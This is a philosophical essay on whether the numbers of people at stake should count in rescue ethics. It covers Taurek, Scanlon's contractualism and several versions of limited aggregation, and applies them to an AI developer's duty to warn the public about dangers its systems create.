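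The best reply to Otsuka concedes that the rescuer combines claims but denies that this is a problem. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, distinguishes how we justify a principle from what it tells us to do. Contractualists may justify a principle only by appeal to individuals' own reasons for wanting it, but an individual may have strong reasons to want a principle that tells rescuers to count people. Zhang argues that the ideal of giving everyone equal consideration supplies such reasons. This answers the charge that a contractualist who counts people contradicts himself. It is a weaker reply to Taurek because, as Muñoz points out, Zhang assumes that two deaths are worse than one.

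Zhang does not defend Scanlon's own tie-breaker. One of his objections starts from the common view that each person in the larger group has a stronger claim to rescue as the gap between the groups widens. Under Scanlon's argument, each person's claim is equally strong whether the group contains two people or a billion. The tie-breaker may therefore determine which group a rescuer should save without making her duty any more stringent. Someone who accepts it can still hold that a developer owes each of eight billion people the same warning it would owe to one.

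### Two pills and three patients

Otsuka rejected the tie-breaker, but he also argued against Taurek's side. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, he tried to show that numbers sceptics are inconsistent. He first considered a drug that can save any one of three people, A, B and C, and a herb that makes it strong enough to save two. The sceptic will presumably say that you should now save any two of them. If it then turns out that B and C are the only pair you can save, she has to say that you may go back to saving A alone. Otsuka admitted that this is surprising but consistent, because saving A alone was wrong only while you could have saved someone else with him.

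His more successful argument involves four paralysed patients, three pills and four ways of distributing them. A smaller case with invented numbers works in the same way. Nina, Omar and Paul will die this week without treatment, and a doctor has two pills. Nina and Omar would each live three more years with one pill, and a second pill would add nothing. Paul would live two more years with one pill and four with both.

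| Who gets the pills | Nina | Omar | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina and Omar | 3 years | 3 years | 0 years |
| Nina and Paul | 3 years | 0 years | 2 years |
| Paul gets both | 0 years | 0 years | 4 years |

Suppose the doctor refuses to add claims and always favours the person who would gain more. She prefers treating Nina and Omar to treating Nina and Paul, because Omar would gain three years from the pill and Paul only two. For the same reason, she prefers treating Nina and Paul to giving Paul both pills, since the second pill would give Nina three years but Paul only two more. But she also prefers giving Paul both pills to treating Nina and Omar, because he would gain four years and they would gain only three each. Whatever she does, she thinks she should have done something else. A doctor who added up the years would treat Nina and Omar.

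In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen reconstructs Kirsten Meyer's challenge that the doctor should not always favour the larger gain. Meyer thinks that if the patients start out equally badly off and each could gain something serious, none has a stronger claim than the others. The doctor then has no preferences that could form a cycle, and she should use a procedure that gives each patient a chance.

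Cohen replies with a case from *Star Trek*. Spock and Uhura are falling into separate volcanoes, and Captain Kirk can save only one. Both would suffer terribly, but Spock would suffer far more because he is half-Vulcan. It seems clear that Kirk should save Spock, although both start out equally well off and face serious harm. If so, a large enough difference in what two people stand to lose gives one of them a stronger claim. Cohen uses this principle to rebuild Otsuka's circle with larger differences.

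Cohen claims that his version relies on nothing Taurek explicitly rejects. This overstates his case, since Taurek denied that a bystander must save C's life rather than B's arm, and anyone who denies that can also deny that Kirk must save Spock. But Taurek's reason was that B's permission to keep his arm passes to the bystander. The two objections are stronger together, because if Parfit is right that the permission doesn't pass, Taurek loses his reason for rejecting the principle that produces the circle.

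Otsuka concedes that people who think the numbers count may have a similar problem. Imagine twenty-six buttons. The first spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain, and each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, until the last spares about 34 million people the mildest of pains. Many of us would prefer each button to the one before it but also prefer the first to the last. Otsuka suspects that we go wrong somewhere in the long series of tiny steps. Sceptics can't explain away the doctor's circle the same way, because it has only three steps, all of them large.

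### Weighted lotteries

A lottery offers a compromise between tossing a coin and saving the larger group. With one person on one side and five on the other, the rescuer could put all six names in a hat, draw one, and save that person along with everyone she can save with them. The five would then have a five-in-six chance of rescue, and the one a one-in-six chance. Everyone's presence affects the odds, so Christine could no longer complain that the rescuer decides as if she weren't there. Cohen thinks someone who favours such lotteries can also escape Otsuka's circle, by giving each patient a chance instead of preferring to give Paul both pills.

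Scanlon answered that the rescuer has a reason to save Christine, not to improve her odds. Once the rescuer has given full weight to saving each person, Scanlon saw no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a lottery. The lottery's supporters can reply that counting leaves the person in the smaller group with no chance of rescue. That reply has some force when the groups are one and two, though it means accepting a one-in-three chance that two people die to save one. When the groups are one and eight billion, the lottery almost always gives the same result as counting, and in the rare case where it doesn't, eight billion people die.

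Someone who can't decide between Taurek and his critics has a practical reason to save the larger group. Sung (2022), in *Never Just Save the Few*, argues that even a rescuer who is almost convinced by the numbers sceptics should not just save the few. Taurek allows her to save the many and most of his critics require it, so she does nothing wrong on either view if she saves them.

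## Is one person's claim enough to require a warning?

The drug in Taurek's example is too scarce to save everyone, but a warning isn't used up by the people who read it. Once a developer has published one, reaching another eight billion readers takes almost no extra effort.

Numbers sceptics don't object to helping more people when nobody loses by it. Taurek's paper never discusses this, but Muñoz notes that Taurek reportedly accepted it in conversation. Otsuka makes it part of his definition of a numbers sceptic, who agrees that you must save one person rather than nobody, and must save an extra person whenever you can do so without giving up anyone else. Together, these two duties imply that if a developer must warn any one of eight billion people, it must warn them all.

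People sometimes compete with each other when they act on a warning. If a whole town hears that the dam is failing and there is only one road out, each driver slows down the next. But in Case A, the warning works by getting governments and other companies to act, which reduces the danger for everyone at once.

Otsuka also assumes that the rescuer can help with only a trivial sacrifice, which may not be true of a developer. The developer faces a conflict between the people in danger and the people a warning would burden. Someone who refuses to add up claims can still compare one person's claim from each side, and Scanlon's contractualism includes a detailed account of how to do this.

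### Objections one at a time

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon's test concerns principles for the general regulation of behaviour. To apply it, we take a principle that would permit an act and find the person with the most serious objection to that principle. Then we do the same for each alternative principle. If a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden someone else more, I cannot reasonably reject it. An act is wrong if any principle that permitted it could be reasonably rejected by someone.

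Each person has to object on her own behalf. In Scanlon's words, all that counts is "various individuals' reasons for objecting", so a thousand people with small complaints cannot pool them against one person with a large complaint. This restriction also applies to companies. Suppose a warning would reduce a developer's value by $200 billion, and two million shareholders own equal parts of it. Each shareholder could object only to losing $100,000, because nobody would lose the full $200 billion. Philosophers usually discuss the ban on adding up complaints as a problem for large groups in danger, but it also weakens the developer's excuses for not warning them.

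The test depends on what people could reasonably reject, so an objection counts even if nobody raises it. This matters because people who don't know of a danger can't complain that nobody told them. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who thought that a moral principle must give every citizen sufficient reason to accept it by that citizen's own standards. On Gaus's view, one person who thought others undeserving could rule out a duty to help them. Scanlon requires anyone who rejects a principle to take account of other people's reasons for wanting it, so an executive can't escape the duty to warn people by not caring about them.

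### Rescue and helpfulness

Scanlon used his test to defend two principles about helping. Under the Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. The Principle of Helpfulness covers people who are not in desperate need. Liao describes Scanlon's example in *What We Owe to Each Other*, a 2002 review of Scanlon's book of the same name. Suppose you know something that would save another person a great deal of time and effort in her life's project. Scanlon thought it "would surely be wrong" to keep it from her simply out of indifference, with no compelling reason not to tell her.

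Liao doubts that there is any such duty. He imagines being so rich that he could easily buy a yacht for someone who dreams of sailing around the world. Buying it would be generous, but he doesn't think he would be obliged to. He thinks we may owe people the necessities of a good life, such as food, water and education, but not whatever their projects need. He also objects that Scanlon's principle just records an intuition, and that the test does nothing to support it.

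The yacht example is a good reason to doubt a broad duty of helpfulness, but giving someone a yacht is less like sharing the piece of information than Liao suggests. A rich man who must buy one stranger a yacht must presumably buy the next stranger one too, and he will eventually run out of money. But someone with a useful fact can tell everyone. A person must be alive to have a good life, so even Liao's narrower duty seems to cover a warning about a deadly danger. If the warning involves no sacrifice, helpfulness would require it even in Case B, where each person has very little at stake.

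It is less clear how great a sacrifice the duty to warn can require. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argues that Scanlon's reasoning requires even great sacrifices, such as giving away most of one's income, as long as the sacrifice is significantly less bad than what it prevents. By contrast, Barry and Øverland (2011) argue in *How Much for the Child?* that you generally don't have to make more than a moderate sacrifice even to save a child who is dying in front of you, although they think some cases demand much more.

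Scanlon has tried to explain why his view does not require every sacrifice that would help someone else more. Parfit had challenged him with the case of Grey, who could give White one of his organs. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. If the person with more to lose always won, Grey would have to give up the organ, and most people don't believe he must. Scanlon replies that we have to consider what living under such a principle would be like. White could keep his new organ only until someone else would gain more from it, so the right to demand it would be worth much less than it seems. Everyone also has a strong reason to want secure possession of their own organs.

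A drowning person's claim to rescue has no such weakness, and Scanlon thinks a passer-by who would lose little must help. A claim to be warned resembles this one, because nobody will take White's warning from him to give it to someone else. The developer can still say that it needs some security against other people's demands, but that is a weak reason not to warn people about a danger it created.

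### Case A, one person at a time

The Rescue Principle doesn't settle Case A by itself. The warning will probably make no difference to whether anyone dies, since there was a 99% chance that everyone would survive without it. Much of the burden of warning would also fall on people who have no say in the decision, such as the developer's employees. *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* argues that burdens on people other than the helper also affect whether there is a duty to help. Scanlon's test can include these burdens, because an employee can object on his own behalf.

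Suppose a warning would cost only money and jobs. Ines lives far away and has no connection with the developer. Tom, an engineer, will lose his job if the developer loses its lead, and nobody else would be harmed more. The founder might lose billions, but if she stays rich, her life will change less than Tom's. Scanlon is inclined to accept that the importance of a gain or loss can depend on how badly off the person would otherwise be.

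1. A principle permitting silence would deny Ines a 1-in-200 better chance of survival.
2. A principle requiring the warning would cost Tom his job.
3. If Ines's objection is stronger, she can reasonably reject the principle permitting silence, and Tom cannot reasonably reject the one requiring the warning.
4. In that case it would be wrong for the developer to keep quiet.

If Ines would otherwise live another forty years, a 1-in-200 chance is worth about ten weeks of life to her on average. Few people would take a job for a year at ordinary pay if it added a 1-in-200 chance of being killed. Losing a job is serious too, but most people find another, and money can make up for much of what they lose in the meantime, whereas no one can compensate Ines if she is dead.

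Tom's objection is also weaker than it looks, because he is one of the eight billion and the warning improves his chance of survival as much as hers. He can object only to his overall loss, which is the value of his job minus the value of being safer. This subtraction doesn't break the ban on adding up different people's gains and losses, since both values are Tom's. If he would rather lose his job than run the extra risk, he has no objection. When this is true of everyone who would bear a cost, the warning is better for everybody, and even Taurek could approve of it.

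Suppose instead that Tom would rather keep his job. Let *v* be the value of a 1-in-200 better chance of survival, and let *L* be what Tom loses with his job. Ines loses *v* if the developer keeps quiet, and Tom loses *L − v* overall if it speaks. Her objection is stronger if *v* > *L − v*, that is, if *L* < 2*v*. Tom's objection would be stronger only if losing his job were worse than a 1-in-100 chance of being killed, which for most people it surely isn't.

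So the developer has a duty to warn, even without adding one person's claim to another's. The argument would be the same if Ines and Tom were the only people in danger. It does depend on a judgment about how bad it is to lose a job, and Scanlon admits that such judgments can be less clear than the moral conclusions they are supposed to explain. It also relies on measuring claims in advance, which contractualists disagree about, but that disagreement matters more in Case B.

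The warning may not be all that Ines can demand. In one of Scanlon's examples, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, city officials have to dig up hazardous waste. They may go ahead if they take proper precautions and warn everyone to stay indoors. A woman who climbs over the barriers out of curiosity has no complaint against them, because they did enough to let her avoid the harm. Ines can't avoid a danger to the whole world by staying indoors, so although the warning halves her risk, it doesn't make her responsible for the risk that remains.

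### What it would take to justify silence

Tom's objection could be stronger than Ines's if the warning did less good. If losing his job is as bad for him as a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, Ines's objection is stronger whenever the warning cuts each person's risk by more than 1 in 2,000. The reduction in Case A is ten times that threshold, while the reduction in Case B is a thousandth of it.

Tom could also point out that a developer might have to issue many such warnings. Scanlon allows that a principle becomes more burdensome if people have to act on it often. Someone who regularly walks past a pond where children play unsupervised may have to rescue them repeatedly, and more often if other passers-by do nothing. Even if she must still do so, the burden gives her a reason to want a fence or a lifeguard, and Scanlon thinks it would be wrong for people to take no steps towards arranging one.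 Similarly, a developer that would lose its lead every time it gave a warning has a good reason to press for a rule requiring its competitors to give warnings too, but the burden is a poor reason to keep quiet until such a rule exists.

The result is much more troubling if someone else's life is at stake. Vera is ill, and the warning would delay the developer's work by a year, holding up a treatment she needs and raising her chance of dying by two percentage points. The warning would also make her half a point safer, so her risk would rise by one and a half points overall. Silence would raise Ines's risk by only half a point. Compared one against one, Vera has the stronger claim. Nobody else has a stronger claim than Ines, so it seems the developer should keep quiet for Vera's sake. But across eight billion people, the warning would save 40 million lives in expectation.

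Parfit used cases of this kind against Scanlon. In one, a person called Blue and a million others will die at thirty unless we help. We can either let Blue live to seventy or let everybody, including Blue, live to thirty-five. Blue has thirty-five years at stake in the choice and each of the others has only five, so a one-against-one comparison favours Blue, which Parfit thought clearly wrong.

In another example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia draws from Parfit's work, we can save either one person from a hundred years of agony or a million people from a hundred years minus a day. A contractualist might say that all these people have equally strong complaints, and then use the tie-breaker to help the million. But it is hard to accept that the complaints are equally strong, since a day of agony is a great deal to anyone. It is even harder to see how thirty-five years could tie with five,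 or how Vera's claim could tie with Ines's.

### Can a contractualist say why billions matter?

On the strict test, adding another eight billion people to Ines's side makes no difference. The test can show that the developer must warn them when only money and jobs are at stake, but it cannot explain why their number should make the duty any stronger.

A contractualist might reply that it shouldn't be. Scanlon still finds it implausible that a person on a rock has a stronger objection to being left there because others are on it with her. He can also explain why leaving more people behind is a greater wrong, but only in the sense that it wrongs more people. On this view, a developer that kept quiet in Case A would wrong eight billion people, each as much as if she had been the only one. That seems right, but as with the pharmacist's silence, a graver breach doesn't by itself make the duty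 more stringent. If we accept this reply, the developer would also stay silent for Vera's sake.

Scanlon has since gone further and given up the strict test. He now thinks it was a mistake to compare only the strongest reason on each side, because his theory requires principles to be justifiable in light of everyone's reasons. Anyone who wants to reject a principle must consider all the reasons against rejecting it, and these can add up. His example is a father who wants to stay at work to revise a paper. His wife would like his help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Together their wishes may be reason enough to go home, even if neither would be on its own.

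He applies this to a rescuer who can save either four people, W, X, Y and Z, or three others, A, B and C. Suppose a principle permits the rescuer to save the three, and W objects on her own behalf. If her objection succeeds, A, B and C will die, but X, Y and Z will live, and their reasons balance those of A, B and C. This leaves nothing to counter W's own reason to be saved, so she can reasonably reject the principle, as can X, Y and Z. The numbers therefore determine whether an objection succeeds, even though only individuals object.

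This argument is simple because all seven stand to lose the same thing. To apply it to Vera, we would need to know how many people's half-point chances balance her point and a half. Scanlon has no general account of how to make such comparisons and doesn't know of a satisfactory one. He also holds that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision, a restriction that is meant to stop many small pleasures from outweighing great pain.

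In his revised view, many small claims can together count against someone's objection, but they still cannot together form one, because no single person has them all. This asymmetry may matter less than it seems, because Ines can object on her own behalf, however small her claim. If the claims of billions of others are relevant and enough of them balance Vera's, no claim is left to count against Ines's, and the developer must give the warning. The same reasoning might require a warning in Case B, unless a 1-in-two-million chance is too small to be relevant.

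Scanlon thinks that adding up reasons should be uncontroversial when it happens within one person's deliberation. Taurek would have disagreed, since he thought that sparing many strangers a mild pain gave you no better reason to suffer a worse pain yourself than sparing one stranger did. The father in Scanlon's example has special reasons to care about his wife and daughter, so the example doesn't show that strangers' losses add up for someone with no connection to them. A numbers sceptic can therefore disagree with Scanlon, but only by accepting that Vera's claim is enough to keep eight billion people from hearing of the danger.

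## Can many small losses outweigh the claims of those in danger?

If we can add up the claims of billions of people in favour of a warning, we can also add up the claims against it of everyone it would inconvenience. A public alarm about an AI system might delay a useful product, slightly reduce people's savings and give them a few anxious nights. These losses would be small for each person, but hundreds of millions of people might bear them.

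Suppose a developer learns that a fault in its assistant will shut down the ventilators at a small clinic tonight, killing five patients. Nobody at the clinic is answering the phone, but the staff would see a public alert. The alert would also disturb the assistant's 500 million other users, and for each of them this would be about as bad as losing one waking minute of life. At sixteen waking hours a day, 500 million minutes come to more than 1,400 years. If each patient would otherwise have lived another forty years, the five would lose 200 years in total. Anyone who only adds up the losses has to conclude that the developer should keep quiet.

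Adding up the small losses favours silence here because the danger and the burden fall on different people. In Cases A and B, they can fall on the same people. If the warning in Case A cost each of the eight billion people $20, each would get a 1-in-200 better chance of survival, which is well worth the money. In Case B, $20 would buy only a 1-in-two-million better chance, and many people would rather keep the money. Multiplying the gains and losses by eight billion doesn't change either judgement. So the dispute about small losses matters most when they fall on people who are not in danger themselves.

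### The transmitter and the train

Scanlon's best-known example of such a conflict, from *What We Owe to Each Other*, is the Transmitter Room. Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if we wait. Scanlon thought we must free him at once, however many people are watching.

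Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a similar case, Late Train. A driverless train is heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it by pulling a lever, which will make all the passengers somewhat late. It seems clear that she must pull it, however many passengers there are. Curran sets aside the possibility that a long enough train would carry somebody who needs urgent medical care. A real warning may well delay somebody like that, as it delayed Vera's treatment, but then the choice is between one life and another, and the small losses are no longer the issue.

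Someone who agrees that the bystander must stop the train could say that no number of late arrivals is as bad as a death, or that enough of them might be worse but the bystander must still do so. Curran finds the second explanation more plausible, and it fits Parfit's suggestion that the urgency of a claim may not match the badness of the outcome. On this view, the developer could accept that its alert will do more harm than good overall and still have to issue it.

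In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that we accept such trades in daily life. He pointed out that a lower national speed limit would save many lives, yet few people think we are obliged to introduce one. We let some people die on the roads so that the rest of us can arrive sooner. If convenience can outweigh those deaths, it is hard to see why it can't outweigh a death on a railway line.

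The obvious difference is that most people who run the risks of fast roads also benefit from them. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) isolates this difference with a shipwreck case. One passenger has washed up on a desert island and will die of thirst without water. The others are on a less arid island and will only get migraines. A ship with drinking water can reach only one island. If it goes to the desert island, everyone will get a migraine but no one will die. If it goes to the other island, the lone passenger will die and the others will be fine. Because of fog, none of the passengers knows which island they are on. If there are enough of them, each might sensibly accept a tiny chance of death in return for almost certainly being spared a migraine.

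The man on the track has no such reason to let the train run on time, and the patients in the clinic have none either, so Norcross's example doesn't show that small losses can outweigh their claims. The example is still awkward for anyone who would stop the train, because cars also kill small children who have never driven. They have to say that fast roads benefit even those children, perhaps by getting ambulances to them sooner, or that the speed limit should be lower. Both are probably true to some extent.

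### Which claims are relevant?

Many people who would stop the train would also save a large enough group from paralysis rather than one person from death. Those who defend both judgments try to justify adding up claims in some cases but not in others (Horton 2021, *Partial aggregation in ethics*). They usually do this through limited aggregation, which allows claims to be added together against a stronger one only if each is close enough to it in strength.

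Kamm's version is a principle of irrelevant utilities, under which some gains and losses are too small to affect a decision when others have much more at stake. In her example, a rescuer can save only one of two people from death, and if she saves the second she can also cure a third person's sore throat. Although the two deaths are equally bad and the cure would be a good thing, Kamm thinks the rescuer should not choose whom to save on the basis of a sore throat.

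Steuwer (2020), in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, argues that simpler ways to stop headaches from outweighing a death fail. If a death were infinitely bad, no number of paralyses could outweigh it, and two deaths would be no worse than one. Alternatively, the total badness of headaches could approach a ceiling as their number grows. But if the total badness of serious harms had a ceiling too, saving one more person from such a harm would matter less and less as the number of victims grew, and eventually hardly at all. We would then have to save a huge number of people from a severe disability and one person from a headache, rather than save that number plus one from the disability. This conclusion would be especially strange when billions of lives are at stake.

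The most influential version of limited aggregation is the rule that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out in five steps, which amount to this:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if you can't satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would otherwise be.
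4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. You should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve judges whether a claim is "strong enough" by what a person could permissibly refuse to give up. You may keep the use of your legs even if a stranger will die as a result, so a claim to be spared paralysis is relevant to a claim to be saved from death. A claim to be spared a headache is irrelevant, because you may not let a stranger die to avoid one. His later paper *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2017) says that we should count a person's claim if we could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest claim against it.

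Steuwer, who borrows the test, thinks it explains why people with headaches can't complain if we save the dying person. None of them could justify curing their own headache instead, even though they are allowed extra concern for themselves. So they can hardly blame a stranger, who has no such concern for them, for saving the dying person.

The test seems compatible with Parfit's reply to Taurek, even though B may keep his arm only because it is his, which gives a bystander no reason to favour it. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the bystander must still save one person's life rather than another's arm. B's permission only makes his claim count, so that together with enough other people's claims to keep an arm, it can outweigh a life. That seems a reasonable use of the permission, although Victor Tadros criticised the test in *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019). Steuwer is unconvinced by the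 criticism but acknowledges that other philosophers have found it persuasive.

The test also makes limited aggregation depend on how much morality can demand of us. If Ashford is right that we must make even great sacrifices to save a stranger, very few lesser claims are relevant to a death, and limited aggregation gives nearly the same results as pairwise comparison. If we need only make moderate sacrifices, many more claims can be added together.

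### Leo, the paralysed and the headaches

An invented example shows how the rule works. Leo will die unless a doctor treats him, but she could use her time to help other people instead. Leo's claim has a strength of 100, a claim to be spared paralysis has a strength of 20, and a claim to be spared a headache has a strength of 0.001.

| Whom the doctor could help instead of Leo | Total of all their claims | Total of their relevant claims | What Voorhoeve's rule requires |
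|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people with headaches | 10,000 | 0 | Save Leo |
| 8 people facing paralysis | 160 | 160 | Help the eight |
| 4 people facing paralysis and 10 million with headaches | 10,080 | 80 | Save Leo |

A doctor who added up every claim would let Leo die in all three cases, but she would save him each time if she compared claims only one against one. Under Voorhoeve's rule, she would count the claims of people facing paralysis but never those of people facing headaches.

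The developer's alert is like the choice between Leo and the headaches. No user could decently refuse to give up a minute to save a patient's life, so none of the 500 million claims is relevant. The developer must issue the alert, and would have to even with a thousand times as many users.

Larger losses might outweigh the claims of those in danger. If the alert would ruin the developer's business, thousands of employees would lose their jobs. Most people don't think you must give up your livelihood to save a stranger. If they are right, the employees' claims are relevant, and enough of them might outweigh five deaths. The same could be true of shareholders. Two million shareholders who each lost $100,000 could not combine their complaints under Scanlon's strict test, but they could under Voorhoeve's rule if each could permissibly keep the $100,000 rather than save a life. Limited aggregation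 can therefore excuse a developer from issuing an alert in some cases where the strict test would not.

The appeal to many small losses is a weaker excuse for the developer than it looks. Steuwer defends his version of limited aggregation only for choices about whom to save from harm, not for choices about harming people. Tomlin points out that someone can favour saving a crowd from headaches over saving one person from death without thinking that we may kill the one to cure the crowd. The developer made the thing that is about to kill people, so it is closer to the man who lent out his car with bad brakes than to a doctor with too many patients.

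When billions of people are in danger, limited aggregation mostly supports a warning, whereas pairwise comparison seemed to require silence for Vera's sake. Ines could surely refuse to run an extra half-point risk of death to spare Vera a risk of one and a half points, so Ines's claim is relevant. If the strength of a claim is proportional to the size of the risk, four people in Ines's position outweigh Vera, and there are billions of them. It is much less clear whether the small chance of death in Case B gives someone a relevant claim.

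### Going round in a circle

Kowalczyk describes three islands whose inhabitants urgently need medicine. One person on the first island will die without it, a thousand people on the second will each lose an arm, and a million on the third will each lose a finger. Suppose an arm is relevant to a life and a finger to an arm, but a finger is not relevant to a life. A captain who can reach only the first two islands should save the thousand arms rather than the life. If she can reach only the second and third, she should save the million fingers rather than the arms. If she can reach only the first and third, she should save the life rather than the fingers, so the three verdicts form a cycle.

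Critics including Parfit and Norcross have objected to this kind of circle because it violates transitivity, the principle that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. It resembles the circle that Otsuka used against numbers sceptics, but here the captain can still decide where to go. If all three islands are within reach, a life is at stake, so the fingers don't count. The arms outweigh the life, so she should go to the second island.

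Tomlin, who goes on to attack limited aggregation on other grounds, doesn't think the circle is a serious problem, because even utilitarians should expect such circles. For them, the value of choosing someone can depend on who is turned down. Suppose a utilitarian has to give a prize to Ann, Bea or Cal. The audience would be happiest if Ann won and least happy if Cal won. But Cal would be so miserable about losing to Ann in particular that Cal should win if they were the only two candidates. So in contests between two candidates, Ann should beat Bea, Bea should beat Cal, and Cal should beat Ann.

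A related objection is that adding the first island changes the captain's choice between the other two. With only the second and third islands in reach, she should save the fingers. Once she learns of the dying person on the first island, she should switch to saving the arms, even though this doesn't help him. Voorhoeve and Kamm defend the switch by arguing that it would be disrespectful to let someone die for the sake of other people's fingers, but not for the sake of their arms.

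This is a good reply if limited aggregation is a view about whom we should help. Larry Temkin also applies it to which outcomes are better, so he has to consider that outcome A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. That is much harder to accept, because an outcome's value doesn't seem to depend on what else someone could have done.

### The lifeboat that turned round

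Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have different amounts at stake. He uses mild and severe impairments, but lost fingers and arms can illustrate the same point. Suppose that saving ten people from losing an arm matters exactly as much as saving one life, and that saving ten people from losing a finger matters exactly as much as saving one person's arm.

A lifeboat can reach only one of two groups. In the north, 111 people will each lose a finger. In the south, eleven people will each lose an arm. The finger claims are relevant to the arm claims and together outweigh them, so the boat heads north. Then the crew learn that another person in the north is dying. If a claim counts only when it is relevant to the strongest claim in the whole case, the finger claims no longer count, and the eleven arm claims outweigh the dying person's claim. The boat must turn round and leave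 her, although the only change is that there is one more person to save in the north.

We could instead compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side. The fingers in the north would then still count, because the strongest claim in the south is an arm. But suppose one person in the north is dying and ten people in the south are each about to lose an arm, and the two sides balance exactly. One person about to lose a finger then joins the northern group, and a billion such people join the southern group. The rule counts the northern finger, because it is compared with an arm, but ignores the billion southern fingers, because they are compared with a life. The one finger therefore breaks the tie, and the boat must go north. Tomlin tried several more complicated rules and feared that none of them could avoid both problems.

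Steuwer tries to solve these problems by balancing claims against each other, starting with the strongest, instead of first sorting them into relevant and irrelevant claims. A claim can balance another only if the two are relevant to each other. Anyone with a strong claim can also veto counting claims irrelevant to hers if counting them would mean she isn't saved. In the lifeboat's first case, the dying person's claim balances ten of the eleven arms, and the 111 fingers outweigh the last one. The fingers are on her side, so she has no reason to veto them, and the boat keeps going north. In the second case, counting the billion fingers would mean she isn't saved, so she vetoes them. Her veto also excludes the northern finger, and the two sides still balance.

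Steuwer has a plausible reason for the veto, which may otherwise look as if it was chosen just to get the right answers. He thinks we owe a respectful justification to everyone we fail to save. We can tell a dying person that we were busy saving many others from paralysis, but telling her that we were busy curing headaches would trivialise her death.

### Merging the wards

Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) presents what he calls a fatal dilemma for limited aggregation. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation’s non-fatal non-dilemma*, illustrates it with a hospital that can treat only one of two wards. The numbers here are simplified, and ten fingers again count as much as one arm, and ten arms as much as one life.

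Ward A contains one dying patient, and Ward B contains a thousand people who will each lose a finger. The hospital should treat Ward A. Then twenty people who will each lose an arm arrive in Ward A, and eleven arrive in Ward B. Ward A has gained more of these patients, so the hospital surely has even more reason to treat it. But suppose the hospital balances the strongest claims first and nobody has a veto. Ten arms in Ward B balance the death in Ward A, and the eleventh balances one of Ward A's twenty arms. The thousand fingers in Ward B then outweigh the nineteen arms left in Ward A, so the hospital now has to treat Ward B.

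Hart agrees that any view with this result is hopeless. The hospital can avoid it by treating Ward A, but then it faces the other half of the dilemma. The people in Ward B lose the combined choice, even though they would have won both choices if these had been separate. Eleven arms would have outweighed the death, and a thousand fingers would have outweighed twenty arms.

Horton shows how odd this is by imagining two pairs of buttons, one pair for each of the separate choices. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you should press the two buttons that save the people in Ward B. If your arms are slightly longer, you may press the other two together. It is absurd that whom you should save could depend on the length of your arms.

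Steuwer and Hart both point out that the same patients can be paired the other way. Ward A then wins both comparisons, because a dying person comes before a thousand fingers and twenty arms outweigh eleven. Anyone who accepts limited aggregation and also believes that two winning groups must still win when combined would have to treat both wards, which is impossible. So defenders of limited aggregation must give up the belief about combining groups. Horton can answer that they should give up limited aggregation instead, since someone who adds up all the losses never faces this problem.

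Hart therefore tries to explain why combining the choices matters. He suggests matching each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. When the wards are separate, a death has to be matched with arms because no claim is closer. Once they are merged, the eleven arms in Ward B can be matched with eleven of the arms in Ward A. This leaves nothing to balance the death, so the fingers can't count and the hospital should choose Ward A. Matching claims this way also gives people a better explanation, because someone who loses an arm learns that the hospital was saving other people's arms rather than fingers.

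Hart also argues that Horton's buttons are not like the wards. Choosing in one pair of buttons leaves the other choice open, so you should decide about each pair separately, however long your arms are. In the merged wards, treating some patients means abandoning others, so the hospital has to decide about everyone at once. This answers the point about reach, but it could still surprise a developer that it might issue different alerts if it decided about each one separately than if it had to accept or reject a single policy covering them all.

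It is still unclear which version of limited aggregation is best. According to Hart, Tadros thinks that a lost finger can no longer create a duty to help when it competes with a death. Tadros also treats relevance as a relation between particular claims and doesn't set a single standard for the whole case. Steuwer thinks such views also need his veto, because otherwise a sore throat could decide who lives. Hart replies that Steuwer's view faces a version of the first half of Horton's dilemma. Peter Graham's *Sequential Claims-Balancing* (2024) has since proposed another view, on which claims balance in sequence. These disputes hardly affect the developer's alert to the clinic, since all these views are meant to stop trivial losses from outweighing a death.

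### Three islands in the fog

Kowalczyk's new puzzle returns to the three islands, but now there is fog. The captain knows that she is between two of them and can't see which two. There are three equally likely possibilities:

- The dying person is on the nearer island, and the people about to lose an arm are on the farther one.
- The people about to lose an arm are on the nearer island, and those about to lose a finger are on the farther one.
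- The people about to lose a finger are on the nearer island, and the dying person is on the farther one.

She can't reach the third island in any of these cases. She can save the people on the farther island just as well as those on the nearer one, except that they will have a stressful wait. In every case, limited aggregation favours the farther island. So it seems she should head there without waiting for the fog to lift.

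But every islander has a one-in-three chance of being on the nearer island and the same chance of being on the farther one. Going to the farther island would give them all the same chance of rescue but add a wait, so they would all vote for the nearer island.

The puzzle arises only for the captain who limits aggregation, because only she would go to the farther island every time. A captain who adds up every loss would stay with the million fingers if the other island held only one dying person. One who uses pairwise comparison would stay with the dying person rather than leave to save the arms. Kowalczyk concludes that the captain who limits aggregation must give up either the principle that she should do whatever would be right however the facts turn out or the principle that she shouldn't do what makes everyone's prospects worse.

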